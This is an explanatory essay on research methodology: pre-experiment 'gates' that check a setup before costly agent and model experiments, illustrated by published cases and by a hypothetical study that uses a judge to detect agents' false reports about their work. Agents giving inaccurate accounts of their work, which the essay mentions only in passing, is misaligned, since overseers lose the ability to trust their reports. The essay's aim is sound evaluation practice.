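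A task with a low score can still be useful. Metoyer set no minimum score for the tasks used during the search, so one that scored 0.6 percent stayed in. The simple methods learned almost nothing on it, but agents with the two rewards that the search selected averaged 29 and 35 percent. A 5 percent minimum would have excluded this task. One of the tasks Metoyer rejected as too hard had scored 0.8 percent, and it might have been useful too.

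A later check changed which reward Metoyer used. The search had scored each candidate on only three runs per task, and choosing the highest scores favors lucky candidates. Metoyer therefore tested the three best from each of two search methods on ten new runs per task. All three from the more sophisticated method scored lower than before, and all three from random search scored higher, which reversed the order of the two groups. The retest took 120 runs, about 8 percent of the 1,560.

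### Failures that narrowed the claim

Some gates do more to prevent wrong conclusions than to save resources. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined the kind of predictor that *EarlyEval* uses to stop rollouts early. Cao used only existing logs and made no new model calls. The main set contained 4,989 rollouts by ten models on SWE-bench Verified.

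Cao's project was originally about predictions that reverse late in a rollout. The first results weren't robust enough under the registered rule, so Cao dropped that question and instead studied whether a predictor trained on some agents gives reliable confidence levels for an agent it wasn't trained on.

An initial check suggested that the predictor was overconfident about GPT-5 mini when trained on the other nine models. It stopped 235 of GPT-5 mini's rollouts because it predicted they would succeed, with an average confidence of about 97 percent. Only 78 percent succeeded, so it counted about 51 failures as successes.

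Cao then tested whether such errors were common. For each pair of models, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight and compared its errors on the two models in the pair. To support a broad claim, the typical difference had to be at least five percentage points. It was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures, so Cao didn't make that claim.

The remaining claim covered two cases. The predictor was about 14 points too confident in predicting GPT-5 mini's successes and about 11 points too confident in predicting Claude Opus 4.6's failures. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training data, the tasks and the confidence threshold. A registered test on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, didn't reproduce either error. In that test, the predictor was never confident enough to predict a success for GPT-5 mini, so the result was inconclusive for that model.

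Two problems weaken even the narrower claim. Cao picked the two cases from 20 because their errors were large, then tested them again on the same rollouts. The error for GPT-5 mini had the same sign in all nine comparisons, but the comparisons aren't independent because they used the same GPT-5 mini rollouts and largely the same training data.

Pinto also had to give up the claim that a quick measurement could predict how much the halfway strength would shift. The measurement seemed to work at first, ranking the first four models perfectly, then the first five. A perfect ranking of four models happens by chance one time in 24. Pinto had registered a rule against claiming success if a published method also worked, and one did. Pinto then registered a prediction that a new model, Gemma 3 12B, would shift upward and have the largest shift of all relative to the model's scale. It shifted downward,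 and Pinto reported that the predictor was wrong.

*From Plato to Aristotle* skipped a test because the estimator failed its check, and so reported no result from that test. Had the researchers run it with a faulty estimator, they might still have obtained a precise-looking number. Their other findings show how much the choice of measurement can matter. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting a similarity score for chance changed its trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85.

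### What the gates cost and protected

The cases differ most in what was at stake when the gate failed:

| Case | Cost of the gate | What it protected | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto, chat gate | Chat runs | Agent runs for each model family | Some families changed by less than 25 points; second condition never ran | Pinto dropped those families |
| Pinto, scaffold format | Free | About $205 | No usable measurement in six cases | Pinto didn't run the experiment |
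| Pinto, stored calculations | A comparison of two lists, after 14,800 rollouts | Only the conclusion | 199 items in one list and 200 in the other | Pinto left the main questions unanswered |
| *Located but Not Releasable* | Three tests on a tiny model | Later experiments that used 4.22 GPU-hours | All three failed | Xun changed the approach |
| *From Plato to Aristotle* | A preliminary check of up to four estimators | One test that relied on them | All failed | The researchers skipped the test |
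| Cao | Analysis of existing logs | A broad claim about agents | Differences too small | Cao narrowed the claim to two cases |
| Metoyer | 70 training runs | 1,900 later runs | Four of seven tasks rejected; no difference between methods | Metoyer used three tasks and doubled the training length |

The only experiment with a dollar figure would have cost $205, far less than the $11,000 honesty study. These cases show that researchers act on failed gates, but they don't show large savings. Metoyer's calibration preceded the experiment that used the most computing. It took about 4 percent as many runs as that experiment, and it increased the total computing used.

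### Whether gating works

The researchers who set the gates wrote all of these accounts, and four of the five papers have a single author. A researcher who ignored a failed gate would have little reason to report it, so published cases probably make gates look more effective than they are.

Metoyer put the search rules in a public repository before the search began, so outsiders can compare them with what happened. Xun recorded a hash of each set of rules in a project log and released the log with the paper, but without an outside timestamp, readers have to trust Xun about the dates.

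Nobody knows what would have happened without the gates. Pinto never ran the $205 experiment, so stopping it could have been a mistake. The same is true of the tasks Metoyer rejected. To measure how often gates stop studies by mistake, researchers would have to run some of the stopped studies, ideally chosen at random. If they ran 20 and none worked, the share of stops that were mistakes could still be as high as 15 percent.

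A cheaper option is to apply a gate to finished studies and see which ones it would have stopped. Sully and colleagues tested futility rules in medicine this way, in a simulation of 33 trials. For agent experiments, researchers could test a judge on 20 labeled transcripts from each of several finished studies, then check whether the studies whose judges failed had less reliable results. They would need to include studies whose results were later found to be wrong, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the gate would have stopped such studies.

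It would also help to know how many gates passed. Pinto's public register makes a rare count possible because it lists every registered design, whether or not it produced a result. Gates stopped all or part of at least three of the 47 designs: the scaffold experiment, the comparison of stored calculations, and the study whose second stage never ran. That is about 6 percent, but the figure comes from one researcher's project and includes a comparison that stopped because a single item was missing.

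## How a gate can mislead

A gate's error rates, such as the 4 percent false-stop rate of the 16-out-of-20 rule, hold only if the check measures something that matters, its code works, and nobody adjusts it after seeing the result. Researchers have reported failures of all three kinds, often in their own studies.

### When the proxy doesn't track the main measurement

One of the most detailed cases involves a small learned simulator, not a language-model agent. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tried to reproduce published results for LeWorldModel, which learns to predict how a scene will change after an action. In its simplest test, the agent is a dot in an arena with two rooms joined by a door. The model turns each image into 192 numbers and predicts how they will change. A planner tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one the model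 predicts will end nearest the goal. Singh trained four models for about $6 each on rented processors and did all the testing on a laptop.

To save time, Singh first tested the planner in a simplified 32-pixel version of the arena. It looked like the real one apart from a border and a slightly different door. With three of the models, the planner did worse than random actions.

Singh also checked the 192 numbers with a probe, a simple statistical model that estimated the dot's position from them. Its R² was 0.99, meaning it accounted for 99 percent of the variation in position. But Singh ran the probe on images from the real arena, so it couldn't detect a problem with the images used for planning.

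Singh found the fault by measuring how far each test image was from the nearest training image, as the model represented them. The typical distance was 61, about 25 times the usual gap between neighboring training images. For images from the real arena, it was 0.01. Each later evaluation began with this measurement and gave no success rate if the distance was above 1. The planning scores were also a clue, because a weak model usually does about as well as chance, and a score well below chance often means the test is broken.

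A proxy can also use the right images and measure the wrong ability. Singh compared how accurately three models predicted a single step with how often the planner reached its goal. A prediction error of 1 is no better than assuming that nothing moves:

| Model | One-step error | Nearby goals reached | Distant goals, 50 steps allowed | Distant goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
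| Original authors' model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Models that predicted more accurately also planned better for nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best planner for distant ones. The other two tended to overshoot. A gate that required an error below 0.5 would have rejected the only model that could reach distant goals and passed the two that mostly couldn't.

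Singh writes that choosing the most accurate of the three models would have meant choosing the worst one for distant goals. It came second in Singh's own figures, although its lead over the original authors' model could be chance. The cause of the differences is also uncertain, because the two accurate models saw three frames at a time and the other saw one. Singh trained each model only once and tested it on 50 episodes.

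Teams can guard against this by comparing the proxy with the main measurement on several setups where they have both, under the conditions of the main run. For an agent study with 50-step rollouts, agreement on five-step tasks isn't enough. A proxy has a one-in-six chance of ranking three models in the same order as the main measurement by luck, so even the agreement on nearby goals was weak evidence. A good proxy score can even hide harm, as with the critic that predicted failures accurately but ruined runs when it intervened.

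### Faults in the gate itself

Singh could afford only four training runs, so the project used four gates:

1. A script copied the project from its repository into an empty folder and confirmed that every file the training needed was there. This catches runs that work only because of a file on the researcher's own computer.
2. A script compared each training setting with the original source code, checked the data and ran a short training loop. Any difference in settings needed a written reason.
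3. Each evaluation checked that its test images resembled the training images.
4. Before each launch, Singh wrote down what each possible outcome would and wouldn't show.

More of the gate failures Singh investigated came from defects in the gate than from defects in the run. A check of the arena's physics used rescaled actions instead of raw ones. Another test was invalid for the batch size used. A log reader opened the wrong file without warning, and a diagnostic rejected a working model because it gave the model the wrong actions. Singh doesn't report how many failures there were, so we can't calculate a rate. The comparison also leaves out false passes, which nobody had a reason to investigate.

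A faulty measurement nearly hid Singh's best result. The validation loss (error on data held out from training) jumped around in three of the four runs, and for a week Singh reported that the models weren't learning. But the training loss was steady or falling in every run. One layer of the network rescaled its inputs using outdated stored averages, which inflated the validation loss up to 300-fold. A gate that required the validation loss to fall could have stopped the run that produced the 94 percent model. Scoring the same saved model in training and evaluation mode exposes this fault, because the two scores should nearly match.

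Missing data can turn a failure into a pass. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate that decided whether a company could release new software. It passed if there were no violations among the checks that had produced a result. When a database wasn't set up, neither of the two false-alarm checks ran, and only six of eight consistency checks did. The gate found no violations and kept passing for about two weeks. The only visible sign of the problem was that it finished in 48 seconds, because much of its work was failing and being skipped.

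Jeon fixed the gate by adding a third result, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. The gate now also compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run.

Skipped checks do more harm when the worst cases are the most likely to be skipped. In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) studied automatic checks on an AI system that builds interactive programs. The software skipped some checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but on only one of 972 acceptable ones, each time because it had classified the build as unsafe to test. It recorded every skip as a pass, so a check that needed the program to be running could catch at most about 84 percent of broken builds.

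The honesty study could have the same problem if some transcripts are too long for the judge and the software counts a missing label as "honest". If 16 percent of false reports are mislabeled this way and the judge catches 90 percent of the rest, its overall sensitivity is 76 percent.

Xu compared 13 checks with the quality of the builds, and only two clearly separated broken builds from acceptable ones. Three never raised an alarm, and another three raised one for at least 96 percent of the builds in each group. A blank-screen detector missed all 90 blank screens that people had labeled. Xu's quality labels also contain errors, because they came partly from the system's own judge. But a check that always gives the same answer can't separate good builds from bad ones, however accurate the labels are.

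A gate's code can also differ from its written rule. In *Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study in post-quantum security, the researchers had registered a rule to stop if their check disagreed with the known answer. It did disagree, but the code didn't count one kind of verdict as a disagreement, so it printed that the rule hadn't been triggered. The researchers followed the written rule, discarded the run and started again with a corrected version.

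### Thresholds that no setup could meet

Some gates fail every study, good or bad. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use a language model to rank ten candidate solutions. They sent the model the same 100 requests twice, a day apart, and their gate required at least 99 of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78 did. All the requests had arrived and all the replies were valid, so nothing in the software's records explained the failure.

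Rankings made on the same day later turned out to match only about 80.5 percent of the time. At that rate, a setup has about a one in 100 million chance of passing the gate, assuming the requests are independent. The four commercial providers tested had typical match rates of 74 to 88 percent, so switching provider wouldn't have helped. The project had made 52,988 requests by the end of the audit. A pilot costing 3 yuan, less than a dollar, finally showed that the threshold was out of reach.

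Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring the quantity in a pilot, then simulating the gate. A good setup should pass at least 90 percent of the time and a degraded one at most 10 percent. The honesty study's first gate required at least 16 correct out of 20. It wouldn't have met this standard, because a judge that is right 70 percent of the time passes it 24 percent of the time. The later gate, which requires at least 40 correct out of 50 for each kind of report, would meet the standard. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time passes it about 98 percent of the time, and one that is right 70 percent of the time passes it less than 1 percent of the time.

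### Testing a gate on known cases

Simulating the error rates doesn't show whether the gate's code works. For that, the team has to give the gate some cases that should pass and some that should fail. For the honesty study's later gate, these could include:

| What the team gives the gate | Correct decision | Likely fault if the gate decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The human labels, copied as the judge's answers | Go | The script matches answers to the wrong transcripts |
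| A judge that calls every report true | Don't go | The script checks only one of the two counts |
| A judge that gives no answers | Don't go | The script counts an absence of errors as success |
| Correct answers for 25 transcripts of each kind, with the rest missing | Don't go | The script uses percentages of whatever it received |
| 40 correct of one kind and 39 of the other | Don't go | The script rounds or averages the counts |
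| 40 correct of each kind | Go | The script requires more than 40 |

All of these checks use made-up files and cost nothing. Jeon recommends always including an input in which every case fails, because a rule that only counts violations may seem to work until it is given such an input. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), one analysis returned no verdict. The researchers could rule out broken software because a test case had already shown that the procedure could return a verdict.

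The cases used to test a gate shouldn't all come from the person who wrote it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies the software that controls agents, reports that authors document where their gates are too lenient but overlook where they are too strict. A colleague could write several correct but unusual closing reports and several convincing false ones. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) recommends including a wrong answer that previously looked plausible.

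The best case with a known answer is often someone else's published result. Singh ran the published model through the new test setup before trusting any score from it. On the first attempt, the model reached 46 percent of its goals, compared with about 87 percent in the published result, even though every check had passed. The planner's successes were unusually quick, and in 22 of its 27 failures it ended up farther from the goal than it had started. Singh traced the problem to actions supplied at the wrong scale. With the scale corrected, the model reached 84 percent of its goals, close enough to the published figure that the difference could be chance.

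### Thresholds that don't carry over

A gate that works in one setting can fail in another with the same threshold. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a neural network would suddenly acquire an ability during training. The first part of the study used 466 training runs in which small networks learned either arithmetic or image recognition. Thresholds fitted to the arithmetic runs didn't work on the image recognition runs, or vice versa.

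The image-recognition runs suggest one reason. A forecaster that combined several signals typically gave warning 10,400 training steps ahead, with few false alarms. When Howe tested it on runs with a changed training method, the warning time fell sharply, because the new method altered the signals that had prevented false alarms. A simpler forecaster without those signals still gave warnings, but it was more prone to false alarms on other data.

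Howe found a similar problem in small language models. The part of the model that attends to the previous word usually develops before the model learns to continue repeated patterns, so it can serve as an early sign of that ability. In runs where the ability couldn't develop, this sign gave false alarms in none of ten runs on a simple artificial language, but in all ten on a language where attending to the previous word was useful for its own sake. Requiring a second sign at the same time left no false alarms in either language.

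A fixed delay between the early sign and the ability was also an unreliable predictor when the learning rate changed. The ability first appeared about 975 steps after the sign, and predictions based on that delay were right in 19 of 20 new runs with different settings. But when Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long. A ratio worked better. The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign did, and a range based on this ratio was right in all five runs of a new test. These results come from one author's work on small models and a single ability, and the preregistrations are kept in Howe's own repository.

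A pass mark that was adequate for coding transcripts may be wrong for customer service transcripts. An alarm rate that changes sharply or drops to zero in the new setting is a warning sign. The team should label a new set of transcripts whenever the agent, the type of task or the scaffold changes, and check that the old pass mark still separates good judges from bad ones.

### When to reopen a closed gate

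A decision to stop may not hold for the next model. Suppose the honesty team requires the agent to solve at least 4 of 20 tasks, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few successes to report. An agent that solves 10 percent of such tasks passes the gate only 13 percent of the time, so the team will probably stop. A successor that solves 30 percent passes 89 percent of the time. If the team wrote only that the study "failed its gate", nobody may think to try again with the successor.

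When the team closes a gate, it should therefore record what failed and what change would justify another test. Here, a new model with better results on similar tasks would justify one. If the judge had failed instead, a stronger agent would not be a reason to reopen the gate. Retesting takes 20 rollouts at $1.84 each, or about $37.

A change to a failed gate has to address the cause of the failure. Another of Zhu and Zhang's gates tested whether a model ranked four solutions in the same order when asked again. It failed because many of the solutions were almost equally good and some were exactly tied. In a simulation with up to 748,000 requests, averaging repeated answers never passed the gate in 500 attempts. For the gate with ten candidates, the problem was mostly random variation, and combining nine answers into each ranking raised the simulated match rate from about 80 to 99.9 percent.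 More requests would therefore be a good reason to reopen the ten-candidate gate, under a newly registered rule, but not the gate with the tied solutions.

### Moved thresholds and repeated attempts

A team can turn a failure into a pass without changing the pass mark by changing what it measures. In the 100 pairs of rankings from Zhu and Zhang, 78 percent matched exactly, but 95 percent had the same top choice, and 98.6 percent of comparisons between two candidates agreed. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could call the model almost perfectly stable. The gate should measure what the main run will use. If the study needs only the top candidate, the gate should test only that, and the team should say so before collecting data.

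A near miss is the hardest failure to accept. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), one result missed its registered criterion by 0.0012. The researchers left it recorded as a miss and registered a separate test on new data. The new test required at least 11 of 12 runs to succeed. All 12 did, and the researchers reported the second result as a success.

Retests are a risk even with a stricter rule than 16 out of 20. If a bad setup has only a 5 percent chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries is

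1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

To keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5 percent over ten tries, each try needs a false-pass rate of about 0.5 percent. Testing one new model after another also counts as repeated tries. With the 4-out-of-20 rule, ten models that each solve 10 percent of tasks have a 76 percent chance of producing at least one pass. Requiring a second pass on 20 new tasks reduces this to about 16 percent. The team should log every attempt, including abandoned ones, because a pass on the tenth try looks the same as a pass on the first.

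In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, a software error let an experiment run to completion during an explicit halt. The researchers permanently ruled out using its result as confirmation and repeated the experiment on independent data.

### Treating a pass as evidence for the hypothesis

A gate tests the setup, so passing it is little evidence that the study's hypothesis is right. *Before the Choice* (2026) used a probe to look inside a language model for information about an option it hadn't chosen. The model passed a preliminary test of its ability to do the task, and the main test had the planned amount of data (293 pairs of cases). The probe still did about as well as guessing, and the researchers recorded the hypothesis as not met.

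A pass doesn't prove that the setup is sound either. Suppose 30 percent of setups have a fatal flaw, and a gate catches 80 percent of those and wrongly stops 2 percent of the sound ones. After a pass, the chance of a fatal flaw is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 8 percent

A drop from 30 to 8 percent is useful, but about one in twelve studies that pass will still be worthless. The honesty team shouldn't describe its judge as "validated" without giving the judge's error rates, and it shouldn't cite passing the gate as evidence that the new instruction works.

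### Objections to gating

Some researchers may worry that gates discourage exploration. Discoveries often begin as results that look like mistakes, and a gate based on what researchers expect will tend to filter out such results. In Singh's study, for example, a bug made the learning rate fall and rise again during one run, which revealed why the validation loss was wrong. A gate that caught the bug would have removed that evidence.

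This objection is a good reason to leave early exploration ungated, especially when it is cheap, but a weaker argument against gates on claims. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, allowed free exploration but let researchers promote an unexpected effect to a formal test only once, with a fixed hypothesis and new data. It also reported a failed gate as a result. The objection matters more for a gate that requires the expected effect to appear in a cheap test, like Pinto's 25-point rule, than for one that checks a judge against known labels, because checking the judge makes a surprising result easier to believe.

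Another objection is that falling prices make gates unnecessary. If rollouts become ten times cheaper, a $5,000 experiment costs $500, and a researcher's time may cost more than the run. The real experiment also tests everything at once, without relying on a proxy. The earlier formula partly supports this objection. With a $500 run, a $50 gate, a 2 percent false-stop rate and a result worth $20,000, the gate loses $203 on average if a failed gate ends the study.

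The gate's value then depends on whether the team would notice the flaw in the results. If it would, it could spend $500 on a repair and rerun the experiment, so the gate would gain only $63. If it would otherwise publish the wrong answer, a gate that leads to the same repair gains about $4,600. Cheap runs don't make flaws easier to see. Each of Singh's training runs cost about $6, yet the wrong arena spoiled the planning results of three of them. Lower prices are a good reason to skip a gate meant only to save computing costs, but the team still needs to test its judge on known cases.

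Written rules can make a small study look more rigorous than it is. A single researcher can publish hashes, dated plans and dozens of gates for an experiment with one model and a handful of runs. Readers may notice the safeguards and overlook how little data there is. Zhu and Zhang state explicitly that their 52,988 requests are not their sample size. Their main analyses used 31 groups of tasks and 100 pairs of rankings.

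Singh had a result that looked even more convincing. In a preregistered experiment, the planner reached 79 percent of goals in the same room but only 40 percent of equally distant goals in the other room. Singh had set the sample size and list of episodes in advance, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100 million. But correcting the scale of the actions cut the difference from 39 points to 13. In another model, the difference was −6 points, which could be chance.

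None of these precautions made up for testing only one model, so the objection is correct. Preregistration adds no data, but the written plan meant Singh had to report the original result next to the two that undermined it. Authors can reduce misreading by listing the number of models, tasks and independent runs beside each gate's result, and by saying whether anyone outside the team confirmed the dates. For a claim about agents in general, testing a second model would usually help more than adding another gate.
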